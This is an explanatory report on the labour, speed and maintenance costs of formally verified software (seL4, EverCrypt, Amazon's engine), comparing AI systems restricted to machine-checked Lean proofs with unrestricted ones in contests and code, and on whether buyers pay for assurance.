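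The team spent another 8.5 person-years extending the proof to cover a faster way of passing messages, security properties, the compiled code and the setup of whole systems. Some of this took little labour because they had already proved that the C code matched a much simpler specification. They could therefore prove security properties about the specification and know that these held for the code. Proving that programs cannot change data without permission took 7.4 person-months, which Klein estimated was a tenth of the labour needed to prove it directly about the code.

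The labour also removed bugs. Student projects and work on a version for another processor had uncovered 16 defects in the C code before the team began the second stage of the proof, which dealt with that code. The proof uncovered another 144. Many were simple typing errors, but some could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in. A competitor who skipped the proof would have saved money at first but paid for some of these defects later.

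Other projects needed fewer lines of proof. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues) describes how Amazon rebuilt the engine that decides whether a customer's request may use a cloud service. The team needed only about five lines of specification and proof for each line of the program, partly because their tools found many of the proofs automatically.

EverCrypt, a library of verified cryptographic code, took about four person-years, including a year of work on tools and testing. From roughly 124,000 lines written by people, the tools produced about 44,000 lines of C and assembly code. That is about 11,000 lines of C and assembly per person-year, compared with fewer than 400 lines for seL4. The comparison overstates the progress, because EverCrypt reused routines from earlier verified libraries and the count includes a lot of automatically generated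 code. Still, it suggests that the labour per line for seL4 is a poor guide to the labour needed to verify other kinds of software.

### What happens when the program changes

Engineers also have to repair the proof when they change the program. The seL4 team's experience shows how much this varies:

| Change to seL4 | Effort to design and write | Effort to re-prove |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | About a day | 2–3 days |
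| New command combining existing ones | 1 day | Less than a quarter of a person-month |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |
| Single-use permission to reply to a message | Not reported; less than 5 per cent of the code | About 1 person-year |

The last change was small but affected the whole proof. Many of the proofs relied on the tightly controlled conditions under which the kernel normally creates and deletes permissions. The change added permissions that appeared and disappeared during ordinary messages, so the team had to find new arguments for many parts of the kernel. Redoing the proofs took 17 per cent as much effort as the original proof.

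A verified AI system's world model would probably show the same pattern. If a grid operator adds another battery of a familiar type, engineers may be able to reuse most of the proof. If households start selling power to each other, the flows on many lines could depend on decisions the old model left out, and a short addition to cover them could invalidate much of the proof.

Some proofs also fail after edits that shouldn't matter, a problem Chakarov and colleagues call "proof brittleness". It happens because the proofs rely on automatic solvers, which can fail to find an answer when the wording of a problem changes slightly. The team had to adopt strict working habits to control it.

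Checking the repaired proof is quick by comparison. Running through all of EverCrypt's proofs one at a time took 5 hours and 45 minutes, and a powerful desktop computer that checked many at once took less than 18 minutes.

Proof saves some maintenance too. Klein points out that nobody has to fix implementation bugs in the verified code. Amazon's engineers can prove that an optimised version of their engine still meets the old specification, or that a new specification won't break what existing customers rely on. These savings grow the longer a program stays in use, but the work of the first proof comes before anyone can use the program.

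### How fast the finished programs run

A proof adds nothing to a program's running time, but early verified systems were slow because engineers had to simplify the programs enough to prove things about them. In the late 1970s, this simplification made a kernel built at the University of California, Los Angeles, run about ten times more slowly. Much later, the German Verisoft project accepted a roughly hundredfold slowdown for its simplified kernel.

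The seL4 team aimed to stay within 10 per cent of the fastest kernels. The table compares seL4 and EverCrypt with unverified software, using measurements by their own developers. Fewer cycles or more megabytes per second means faster software.

| Task and unverified competitor | Hardware | Unverified | Verified | Verified version is | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a message: OKL4 2.1 kernel | 532 MHz ARM1136 | 206 cycles | 227 cycles | 10% slower | 2014 |
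| Passing a message: best unverified seL4 | 532 MHz ARM1136 | 188 cycles | 227 cycles | 21% slower | 2014 |
| Curve25519: fastest published code | Intel i7-7560 | 115,122 cycles | 113,614 cycles | 1% faster | 2019 |
| Curve25519: OpenSSL | Intel i7-7560 | 118,604 cycles | 113,614 cycles | 4% faster | 2019 |
| Download with AES-128: OpenSSL | Intel Xeon W-2155 | 125.2 MB/s | 129.6 MB/s | 4% faster | 2019 |
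| Download with ChaCha20: OpenSSL | Intel Xeon W-2155 | 90.9 MB/s | 84.3 MB/s | 7% slower | 2019 |

Curve25519 is a method two computers use to agree on a secret key, AES-128 and ChaCha20 are encryption methods, and OpenSSL is a widely used cryptographic library.

In 2009, seL4's optimised but still unverified code took 224 cycles to pass a message. The proof then uncovered mistakes in rare cases, and the checks added to fix them raised the time to 259 cycles. Further optimisation reduced it to 227. The team had also written a version that took only 188, and Klein saw no fundamental reason why they couldn't verify it. But each small gain required more proof work, often for one type of processor, so the verified version lagged behind.

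seL4 lost much more speed in the worst case. Some devices need a guaranteed limit on how long the kernel can take to respond to a signal from the hardware. The safe limit for seL4 was 481 microseconds, although the longest delay the team observed was 95. They estimated that they could reduce the limit to about 60 if they dropped the requirement for verification, close to the 41 microseconds of QNX, a commercial kernel. To do that, they would have had to let signals interrupt many more of the kernel's operations and prove that each interruption was safe. Half a millisecond is fast enough for many uses, including a grid order that covers five minutes, but not for all.

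seL4's more recent *Performance*, dated November 2026, makes the stronger claim that seL4 beats every other microkernel by a factor of 2 to 10 on key benchmarks, but acknowledges that independent comparisons are scarce. *Performance Overview*, published by the competing L4Re project, reports measurements on different processors. L4Re takes 702 cycles to pass a message between programs on an ARM Cortex-A72 and 384 on the newer A76, while seL4 takes about 420 on the older A57. These figures are consistent with seL4 being faster, but they don't establish that it is. They also don't show how verification affects speed, because seL4's results don't distinguish verified builds from unverified ones.

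Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's developers, gives a better reason to think that verification slows the kernel only a little. He wrote in 2024, citing a peer-reviewed paper, that passing a message in seL4 takes only about 20 per cent longer than the hardware operations it requires. If so, even a perfect unverified kernel could cut that time by no more than about 17 per cent.

CompCert, a verified compiler that translates C programs into machine code, probably loses more speed. A factsheet from the vendor Indes describes the compiled programs as comparable in speed to those from the standard compiler GCC at optimisation level 1. Developers who don't need a proof can often get faster programs by using GCC's higher levels. CompCert also accepts most, but not all, of the C language, according to AbsInt's *Formally verified compilation*.

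Verified software has had its best results in cryptography. Microsoft's *EverCrypt cryptographic provider offers developers greater security assurances* describes EverCrypt, a library that combines portable C code with assembly code for particular processors. Its developers reused a few routines from HACL*, an earlier verified library, but wrote most of the code from scratch. EverCrypt's portable version of Curve25519 used 15 per cent fewer cycles than a popular unverified version in C. On processors with the instructions it needs, the assembly version was the fastest on record, verified or not.

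An earlier verified version of AES-GCM, the encryption algorithm that protects most secure web traffic, was six times slower than OpenSSL's. To close the gap, the EverCrypt team translated OpenSSL's code into a language they could verify, and matched or exceeded its speed. Verified code can therefore be aggressively optimised. But developers of unverified code had found most of the optimisations years earlier, so the verified version reached that speed late.

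### Code that engineers optimised because they had a proof

Fast code is often intricate, and engineers may avoid an optimisation if they can't be sure it is correct. In 2013 a programmer submitted a change to OpenSSL that made AES-GCM faster. The change passed the standard tests but contained an error that would have let an attacker forge messages. Somebody noticed the error before the official release.

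In 2017 researchers published an implementation of Curve25519 that was at least 20 per cent faster than earlier ones on certain Intel processors. A year later, engineers found several serious errors in it by comparing it with verified code. EverCrypt's developers then used similar techniques in their own implementation, proved it correct and made it slightly faster than the 2017 one. Without a proof, a cautious company would have had good reason to keep using slower code.

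A compiler can have the same effect in aviation. Bedin França, Pantel and colleagues evaluated CompCert for flight control software in the strictest safety category. The existing process used unoptimised machine code because its patterns are predictable. CompCert's proof gave engineers another reason to trust the machine code, so they could turn optimisation on. The relevant comparison here is with GCC without optimisation, so CompCert can make the program faster even though it might be uncompetitive elsewhere.

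Amazon reports the largest gain in speed. In 2024 it deployed a verified replacement for its authorisation engine, which handles more than a billion requests per second. Chakarov and colleagues write that the replacement is three times as fast as the old engine, while Amazon's cloud division described the improvement as 65 per cent (AWS, 2024). The two figures roughly agree if AWS meant that each decision takes 65 per cent less time, but the gain is much smaller if it meant that the engine handles 65 per cent more requests in the same time.

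These are all Amazon's own figures, and they don't show how much of the gain came from proof. The old engine had been in use for about a decade, and a careful rewrite without proof might also have made it much faster. Amazon's engineers give a plausible reason why proof helped, which is that they could optimise aggressively and still show that the engine made the same decisions. To measure the effect, another team would have to rewrite the engine without proof, with the same time and money.

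### Projects that succeeded and features they left out

These results probably make verification look cheaper and faster than it would be for most software. Failed projects produce no finished program to test for speed. Verisoft's successor tried to verify Microsoft's Hyper-V, a commercial program that lets one computer run several operating systems. It abandoned the attempt and demonstrated some of its techniques on a small, simplified program instead. After five person-years of work, the kernel project in Los Angeles had completed about 90 per cent of its specification but only 20 per cent of its proofs.

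The successful programs are also small. Amazon's engine has 2,751 lines before translation into Java, and seL4 has fewer than 10,000. Klein considers Linux too large to verify. Larger programs can contain small verified parts, as web browsers do with cryptography, but most of the program remains unverified.

Most importantly, these teams knew what their programs should do. Cryptographers had published exact standards for Curve25519 and AES. Amazon had a working engine with documentation, tests and a huge supply of real decisions to compare against. Even so, Amazon's specification at first missed unusual cases, which the company found by running the new engine alongside the old one for much of 2023. Amazon went through eight versions before the engines agreed on a quadrillion decisions.

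Few proposed uses of verified AI have such a good reference to check against. A grid controller could learn from the operator's existing software, but we have no existing program for checking whether a new AI medical adviser gives harmful advice.

Teams also left out features to keep the proof manageable. The first verification of seL4 left out the kernel's startup code and assembly code. A later proof that programs cannot leak secrets to each other requires the user to disable most hardware interrupts, so programs have to keep checking devices for new data. EverCrypt was introduced without RSA, an older but common encryption method, or a function for generating random numbers, and it had optimised assembly code only for Intel-compatible processors. A company that needed a missing feature had to use unverified code or wait.

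Formal verification can take years. The seL4 team began the full design and proof in April 2005 and finished the correctness proof in July 2009, although students were using the kernel well before then. The proof about leaking secrets followed in November 2012. A competitor willing to accept the defects could have released the kernel years earlier.

Amazon's engine took four years, but that delay did little harm because the old engine kept working. A company with a new product would have had nothing to sell in the meantime.

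Amazon chose a less labour-intensive compromise for Cedar, its language for writing access rules. According to *Verification-Guided Development of the Cedar Authorization Language* (2023), engineers prove properties of a simple model, then use many automatically generated tests to check that the production code behaves the same way. This process found dozens of bugs in the model and the code. It also lets programmers optimise the production code without proving each change. However, the tests could miss some differences between the code and the model, so a regime that strictly required verified software would not accept this approach.

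### The labour that AI-written proofs replace

AI has made the length of a proof a poor measure of labour. One step of DeepMind's proof for Signal's encryption library takes 5.3 million lines, more than 26 times the length of the whole original seL4 proof. AI agents did part of the work, so people didn't necessarily work 26 times as long. Anthropic's count of verified libraries has the same limitation. To compare either project with seL4's $362 per line, we would need to know how many hours people spent on specifications, supervision and review, and what the AI cost to run.

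A repeat of seL4 would take 8 person-years, 6 of them for verification. If AI wrote every proof with no human labour, and people still wrote the kernel and its specifications, the total would fall to about 2.5 person-years, only slightly more than the unverified kernel took.

Eliminating the labour of writing proofs would have saved much less at Amazon. Chakarov and colleagues report that they split their effort evenly between three kinds of work: writing the specification, program and proofs; building a compiler that produced readable Java; and testing the result. Proofs were only one part of the first third. Most of the remaining work was to fit the engine into Amazon's existing software and check whether the specification was right.

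## AI that must give machine-checked proofs and code compared with AI that need not

AI can now write many of the proofs that used to take engineers years, but a system that must prove everything it produces may still fall behind one that can answer without proof. The closest existing test of this is in mathematics and programming, where some AI systems are allowed to give only answers that a proof checker accepts, while others write ordinary prose or code that people must judge. Both kinds of system have attempted the same examinations.

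### How a Lean prover works

Most of the restricted systems write in Lean, a programming language for proofs, with a checker that tests every step. Such a system first needs the problem stated in Lean. It then proposes a proof, runs the checker and uses any error messages to revise the proof.

Suppose a prover has to show that the sum of two odd numbers is even. It writes the numbers as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, and their sum as 2(a + b). Lean rejects this step, and the error message shows which equation failed. The prover changes the sum to 2(a + b + 1), and Lean accepts it. A model writing prose could have written "the sum is clearly even", and a human grader might have accepted that. Lean provers have to spell such steps out, so their proofs are longer, but nobody has to read them for errors.

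Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes AlphaProof, the historical baseline. AlphaProof combines a language model with AlphaZero, a learning method previously used to train programs to play chess and Go through self-play. Another model translated about a million problems from prose into Lean, and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them. It then trained on the proofs that passed Lean's checker, so people did not have to mark its work. DeepMind published the method in *Nature* in November 2025.

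### Results in the same contests

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives school students two sessions of 4.5 hours to solve six problems worth seven points each. In 2024, AlphaProof and a companion geometry system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved four problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into formal language beforehand. One solution took minutes, but others took up to three days, partly because AlphaProof kept training on variations of the problems during the contest. Google also tried a system that worked in ordinary language, but published no score for it and reported only that the results "showed great promise".

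A year later, systems from Google and OpenAI that wrote their proofs in prose each scored 35, according to Chen (2026) in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. OpenAI said its model had 4.5 hours per session and no internet or calculator (*OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*). *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* quotes Google as saying that it gave its model a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general hints.

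OpenAI declined to enter a Lean version of the contest. Its researcher Noam Brown, quoted by the blogger Willison, said this was because the company was working on general reasoning "without the constraints of Lean".

Other companies accepted those constraints and solved as many problems. The start-up Harmonic posted formal proofs for five of the six, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) reports that ByteDance's Seed-Prover and its geometry engine also solved five. But these counts don't show whether the systems finished within the contest's time limit. The proofs could also be very long. Harmonic's proof of the first problem, which Asher and Jiang (2025) discussed in a forum thread, ran to 96,000 characters, about the length of a 16,000-word essay.

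The Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates, has 12 problems in two three-hour sessions. In December 2025 the start-up Axiom Math received the problems from an official proctor as each session began. Its Lean system, AxiomProver, solved eight by the end of the exam and the other four over the following days, according to Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*. A month later, Liu (2026) announced in *Numina-Lean-Agent solves 12 problems on Putnam2025* that an open-source system had also solved all 12 in Lean. Neither team published a comparison score for a system that writes proofs in prose, so these results show what AI restricted to machine-checked proofs can do, but not how it compares with unrestricted AI.

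RedNote and Huawei announced perfect scores at the 2026 Olympiad, where only seven of the 666 students got full marks. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that companies received the problems only after the students had finished, had to answer within a time limit and submitted their solutions to the organisers for grading. RedNote said the rules prohibited any human help.

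Deedy Das, an investor, gave the same problems to systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and Axiom, and reported full marks for all four. Jurnalul's *Inteligența artificială a luat scor perfect la Olimpiada Internațională de Matematică* (2026) reports that AI agents graded this test, whereas the organisers graded the answers from RedNote and Huawei. Axiom's system normally writes in Lean, but neither newspaper says whether it did here. The result is therefore only weak evidence that a system restricted to machine-checked proofs matched the others.

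| Contest | Restricted system | Prose system | Time and human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 2024 | 28/42 (AlphaProof with AlphaGeometry 2) | No published score | Restricted: up to three days; people translated the problems |
| IMO 2025 | Five of six problems (Harmonic; Seed-Prover) | 35/42 (Google; OpenAI) | OpenAI: 4.5-hour sessions; Google: sample solutions and hints |
| Putnam 2025 | 8/12 in exam time, 12/12 later (AxiomProver) | No score alongside | Restricted: no human help with the proofs |
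| IMO 2026 | 42/42 (Axiom; unofficial, possibly not in Lean) | 42/42 (RedNote) | RedNote: official time limit, no human help |

AI now needs less human help to translate problems into formal language. In 2024, people wrote the formal versions. By 2026, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), researchers could give AxiomProver a problem in ordinary language and it would translate it into Lean. This saves labour, but someone still has to check the translation against the original.

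### What the proof requirement costs

Nobody appears to have run both kinds of system on the same contest and published the resources each used, so any estimate of the overhead has to rely on rough comparisons. AlphaProof took three days, 16 times as long as the 4.5-hour session that OpenAI's model had a year later. Some of that difference must come from a year of progress in AI, so 16 probably overstates how much the proof requirement slowed AI at the time.

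Checking proofs also takes computing power. Bursuc and colleagues report that Harmonic used half a million processors to run Lean for its Olympiad work. A system that answers in prose doesn't need this computing power, but people have to grade its answers.

The best figures on the cost of proofs written in prose come from Cline, a company that sells a coding tool. Its *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol earned full marks on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad for $3.23, or about 54 cents per problem. A much smaller model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, reached the gold-medal standard for 12 cents in total. These prices understate the full cost because Cline ran several attempts and counted only the cost of each model's best answer to each problem. AI models also did the grading.

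AxiomProver used about 105 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) on the 12 Putnam problems, or 8.8 million per problem. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, that is $88 per problem, about 160 times the cost per problem for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the two systems were tested on different contests, and AxiomProver's results are seven months older.

Axiom also lists between 43 and 518 minutes of work per problem, but these figures probably do not all measure elapsed time. It lists 270 and 354 minutes for two problems from the second three-hour session, yet counts both as solved in time. The system may have worked on several parts of a problem at once.

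Lean proofs have since become cheaper to find. Numina's system runs on general-purpose models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the expensive special training that earlier provers needed. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) claims that a simple agent built on such models can match specialised provers at a hundredth of the cost. The same reduction would bring AxiomProver's cost down to 88 cents per problem, less than twice the price of the prose answer. In contest mathematics, a Lean proof could therefore cost anywhere from about twice to well over a hundred times as much as a prose answer.

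### OpenAI's research results

Research problems are a harder test because nobody has an answer sheet and an error can go unnoticed for months. In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten problems written by research mathematicians. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. After experts commented, the company judged at least five of its ten attempts likely to be correct, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. One attempt OpenAI had been confident about turned out to be wrong.

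A Lean prover might have solved fewer of these problems, but it would not have presented a false proof as a solution, assuming the problem was stated correctly in Lean. For a mathematician who wants to build on a result, that could be more useful than a few extra answers.

By August, OpenAI was combining the two approaches. It announced that an early version of GPT-6 Astra had solved ten open mathematics problems. According to the company's account, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model first found the arguments, using about $2,000 of tokens in total. People then worked with the model to turn the arguments into manuscripts, after which the model formalised each argument in Lean. Quartz (2026) reports that the Lean files contain no "sorry", which makes Lean accept a step without proof.

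So all ten results eventually met the restricted standard, although the model didn't have to meet it when finding them. A gatekeeper could work the same way, since it restricts only what the AI releases. The overhead would then be the cost of formalising a finished argument, which is probably lower than the cost of searching for one in Lean. But OpenAI didn't give a separate price for the formalisation, so the overhead factor can't be calculated even in this case.

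On 6 October OpenAI released far more, with 722 manuscripts covering 372 families of related results, from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average result took about three hours of computation in ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive chat service. OpenAI published only the results it considered significant, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* explains, so dividing 372 by 4,000 does not give the model's success rate.

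About 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean formalisation, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). If each family has one main result, about 156 results were formalised and 216 had no machine-checked proof. OpenAI has warned that the unformalised results could contain errors.

On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof, and it revised 14 others to correct arguments, clarify conditions or repair proofs. These 17 make up 2.4 per cent of the release. The true share with errors is probably higher, since specialists had by then had only a day to read hundreds of papers. Techno-Science doesn't say how many of the 17 had Lean proofs, so the corrections don't show how much more reliable the formalised results are.

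Outsiders can't work out the cost of individual results either. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI withheld the prompts and the computing time for each problem. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland argued that, until others can use the model, people should treat as unverified the claim that a single agent solved these problems in one attempt. His doubt is about how OpenAI obtained the results, which doesn't affect whether a Lean proof is valid.

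A rule that allowed only machine-checked mathematics would have held back 58 per cent of OpenAI's main results on the day of release. Some would only have been delayed, because OpenAI plans to add more formalisations as they become available, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. Nobody knows yet how many of the remaining results OpenAI can formalise, or how many are wrong.

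Formalisation also sometimes leaves part of an argument unproved. Axiom Math (2026) lists several of its own results as formalised "assuming existing literature", which means Lean has checked that they hold if the published theorems they rely on are true. A strict regime would have to decide whether that is enough. It might not be, because published proofs can contain errors. The same list reports that Axiom's engineers found counterexamples to an assertion in a published proof about finite groups while formalising it. Mathematicians had trusted that proof, though other proofs of the theorem remain valid.

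### Code that comes with a proof

The statement of a mathematical problem usually fits in a few lines, and experts can agree on what it means. A program's specification can be much longer and easier to get wrong. A specification is correct if it describes what people want. Code is correct relative to that specification if it does what the specification requires for every permitted input. A proof is correct if each step follows. A proof checker can establish only the last of these without people's judgement about what they want.

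Suppose a company asks for a program that sorts its employees' salaries, but the specification requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list provably meets this specification, since an empty list contains nothing out of order, but the program is useless. The specification should also have required the output to contain exactly the same salaries as the input.

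Bursuc, Tegmark and colleagues tested how well AI produces code and proof together from a formal specification, which they call vericoding. Their benchmark has 12,504 specifications, but some had defects, so the experiments used only those that passed quality checks. Each model usually had five attempts at a task and received the checker's error messages after each failure. The researchers blocked ways of cheating, such as telling the checker to assume something false, from which any conclusion follows.

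The languages differ in how much of the proof the model must supply. Automatic solvers do much of the work in Dafny and in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, while in Lean the model must supply more of the steps itself. Some of the tasks come from HumanEval, a collection of short programming problems long used to test ordinary coding.

| Language | Best single model, all tasks | Solved by at least one of nine models | Best single model, HumanEval tasks |
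|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% | 72.8% |
| Verus/Rust | 30.9% | 44.3% | 15.5% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% | 3.7% |

The paper's headline figures of 82, 44 and 27 per cent count a task as solved if any of the nine models solved it. The lower figures for single models are more relevant to a programmer who uses only one. Verus is harder than Dafny partly because it has to handle details such as numbers too large for the computer to store in the chosen format. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that the models did worst in Lean because developers had trained them mostly on mathematical proofs and much less on proofs about programs.

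Since 2024, leading models have passed the tests for roughly nine in ten HumanEval problems in ordinary Python. The drop to 72.8 per cent in Dafny and 3.7 per cent in Lean is not a direct measure of the difficulty that proof adds, because the tasks aren't equivalent. An ordinary coding test describes the problem in English and accepts any program that passes a limited number of checks, so a program with a rare bug can pass. Vericoding gives the model a formal specification and requires a proof that the program meets it for every permitted input. Models have also seen far more Python than Dafny or Verus in training. However, a weak specification can make a vericoding task easier than the original problem.

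The proof is the hard part of vericoding. Bursuc and colleagues found that models easily wrote the programs but struggled to prove them correct. Adding English descriptions to one set of tasks did not significantly improve success, so missing explanations were probably not the main problem. Longer solutions failed more often. This matters because most of the tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code, while models must repair much larger programs in ordinary coding benchmarks such as SWE-bench.

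Some of the successes were less useful than they appear. The researchers inspected a random sample and found that about 9 per cent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 per cent were poor translations of the original. In about a quarter of the sample, the AI had therefore proved something different from what the task was meant to require. A better prover would not have fixed this, because the fault was in the specifications.

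These scores come from models released by the summer of 2025. They probably understate what AI can do now, because Anthropic's and DeepMind's systems have since helped to verify large software libraries. Newer benchmarks are also closer to everyday engineering. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses the vericoding tasks alongside Dalek Bench, where a model must complete unfinished proofs inside an existing Lean project, using the project's own definitions and leaving the trusted specification unchanged. Maintaining a program like seL4 requires much the same work.

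### How the gap has changed since 2024

In contest mathematics, requiring machine-checked proofs no longer lowers scores much. In 2024, only the system with this requirement had a published score, and in 2025 both kinds of system solved five of six problems. Contests can't reveal much more, because they can't distinguish between systems that get full marks. The remaining disadvantage is mainly the extra computation the requirement takes, which has probably fallen since AxiomProver's Putnam run.

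Part of the reason is that provers now run on unrestricted models and gain from the same advances. But the gap is still large in research mathematics. More than half of the main results in OpenAI's October release had no Lean proof on the first day, although some of those results may be wrong.

The gap in code was much wider in 2025, at least outside Dafny. In the one test with a 2024 baseline, models are given a finished Dafny program and its specification and must supply what the verifier needs to complete the proof. The best model's success rate rose from 68 per cent in June 2024 to 89 per cent in 2025. (The paper's abstract gives 96 per cent, which combines several models.) This improvement is large, but the test doesn't cover writing the specification, which a company starting from a request in English would also have to pay for.

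## Whether buyers pay for assurance

AI has made proofs much cheaper to write, but someone still has to pay for the specification, the world model and the work of fitting a verified system into a customer's business. Supporters expect buyers in high-stakes markets to pay for this because they need AI they can trust. To test that, we have to separate the extra that companies pay for trust from what they spend on verification for other reasons.

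A trust premium is the extra revenue a company earns because buyers trust its product. It can come from higher prices or from extra sales. One electricity grid operator might pay £11 million for a verified controller when an unverified one costs £10 million. Another might refuse to connect any controller without a proof, so a company with a verified controller could make sales that its unverified competitors couldn't.

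The company might also verify its controller because a failure would cost it £50 million in compensation and repairs. Avoiding that loss would offset some of the cost of verification, whether or not buyers cared about proofs. If a law required every operator to buy a verified controller, we could learn little from sales about what operators would otherwise choose. Much of the demand for assurance in smart cards, railways and avionics comes from such requirements, so these industries are weak evidence that buyers will pay more for it.

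### The market for lemons

Good products can disappear from a market even when buyers want them, as the economist George Akerlof showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). Suppose owners value their used cars at amounts spread evenly from $0 to $2,000, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner. Everyone could gain if all the cars were sold, but only the owners know which cars are good. At a price of $1,000, owners offer only the cars they value at less than $1,000. Those cars are worth an average of $500 to their owners and $750 to buyers, so nobody will pay $1,000. At $600, the cars on offer are worth an average of $450 to buyers, so nobody will pay that either. The same happens at every price, so trade stops.

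In 2001, Ross Anderson applied this argument to computer security in *Why Information Security is Hard*. Customers usually can't tell a secure product from an insecure one, so a vendor who spends more on security can't charge more for it and loses sales to cheaper competitors. Anderson added that being first to market is so valuable in software that companies often do better to release early and fix problems later. Managers also knowingly buy inferior products from well-known suppliers because they are less likely to be fired if something goes wrong.

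The Financial Cryptography blog post *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) objects that sellers of security products don't know how good their products are either. If so, the case for proof is stronger, because a proof also informs the seller. seL4's developers, for example, learned of defects in their system through its proof.

Akerlof described several ways markets cope with hidden quality. Sellers can offer guarantees and bear the risk themselves. Brands let customers punish poor quality by buying elsewhere next time, and licences show that a professional has met some standard. Buyers could rely on any of these instead of formal proof. A grid operator that doubts an unverified controller could ask a large vendor to promise compensation for any blackout, and might prefer that to a proof it has to evaluate. But the promise covers only what the vendor can pay, and customers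 can't punish a brand for a rare disaster until it has happened.

### A certificate that anyone can check

Good products can drive down the price of bad ones if sellers can credibly reveal quality. Athenarium's *Cars and lemons* quotes the economist David Autor, who calls this the full disclosure principle. Suppose an owner values her car at $1,000, and a buyer would pay $1,500 if he were sure of its quality. She gains from a convincing test that costs $200, but not from one that costs $600. Once most owners of good cars pay for the test, buyers will assume that an untested car is bad.

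Certificates could do this for AI, because buyers can check them without trusting the vendor. If proofs became cheap enough, buyers might start to ask why a product didn't have one.

However, the checker shows only that a product meets its specification under a particular model. Suppose two vendors offer grid controllers, each with a valid certificate that no line will overload. One vendor's model allows for flows up to 12 megawatts above the expected level, and the other's allows for only 2. The controller with the smaller margin can use more of each line's capacity, and its proof is probably easier to find, so it performs better and costs less. A buyer who can't judge the models will choose it. The certificate solves the lemons problem for the proof but not for the model and specification, so vendors have a reason to offer the weakest model and specification that buyers will accept.

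A grid operator employs engineers who could tell a well-assured system from a poorly assured one, and buyers of encryption software can ask for a published standard. A small clinic that buys an AI medical adviser would have to rely on an auditor. Anderson explains how relying on auditors can go wrong. Under the Orange Book, an early American scheme for evaluating secure computers, the government evaluated products because it was going to rely on them. Under the European scheme and the later Common Criteria, vendors paid the evaluators, which gave vendors a reason to seek the most lenient one. Vendors of verified AI would gain nothing by choosing among sound proof checkers, since all of them reject invalid proofs, but they could still look for a lenient auditor of the specification.

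A certificate can reduce a product's value to the buyer. Anderson points out that a court may be less willing to order the release of a certified product's full documentation. A clinic whose patients were harmed might then find it harder to show that the specification was inadequate.

### Intel's division bug

Intel had good reason to pay for proof even if customers paid nothing extra for it. In 1994 users learned that its Pentium processor gave slightly wrong answers to some divisions, although the divider had passed billions of test cases (Harrison, 2003, *Intel's Successes with Formal Methods*). Intel at first offered replacements only to certain sophisticated users. Public anger and IBM's decision to stop shipping Pentium computers forced Intel to offer them to everyone (Los Angeles Times, 1995).

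Intel's *1994 – Annual Report* records a pre-tax charge of $475 million for replacing the flawed chips and writing off stock. That was about 4 per cent of the company's annual sales, which Tech Monitor put at $11.5 billion. Quarterly profit fell to $372 million from $594 million a year earlier, according to The Moscow Times' *'Minor' Chip Flaw*. The final cost may have been lower. The Los Angeles Times reported that Intel had estimated high to avoid taking a second charge.

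Yet customers kept buying. Tech Monitor reported that Pentium shipments doubled from the previous quarter, and Intel wrote that sales of Pentium computers set new records even during the crisis in December. IBM's decision shows that a powerful buyer will refuse a product with a known fault, but not that IBM would have paid more for a proof before anyone knew of the fault.

Intel then made formal verification a regular part of its work. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues) describes how it began as a research project on the Pentium Pro and moved into product development with the Pentium 4. For the Core i7, launched in 2008, proof replaced most testing of the part of the processor that carries out calculations. This took about 20 person-years, with a team about the size of a normal testing team or slightly larger. *Hardware Security Leak Detection by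 Symbolic Simulation* (2021) reports that such verification had been standard in virtually all Intel Core projects for two decades.

If a person-year cost $250,000, the Core i7 work cost $5 million, or about 1 per cent of the 1994 charge. It would have paid for itself if it reduced the chance of a similar loss by just over one percentage point, even without counting savings on the testing it replaced. Kaivola and colleagues justify the work on the grounds that correcting faults can be very expensive and that verification was competitive with testing on cost and time.

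The Core i7 also shows the limits of a proof. Three bugs in the verified part were found only after Intel had made its first chips, though that was the fewest for any comparable part of the processor. One was missed because the specification was incomplete, and another because the team had not yet finished verifying that piece. The third was an error in a protocol, which the circuit followed correctly. Intel fixed all three before the design was ready for production.

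AI developers usually save less by preventing a fault than Intel would have. Intel had to replace physical chips, but a developer can often correct software remotely. Intel's customers could also prove that a chip had divided incorrectly, and proving that an AI gave bad advice is much harder.

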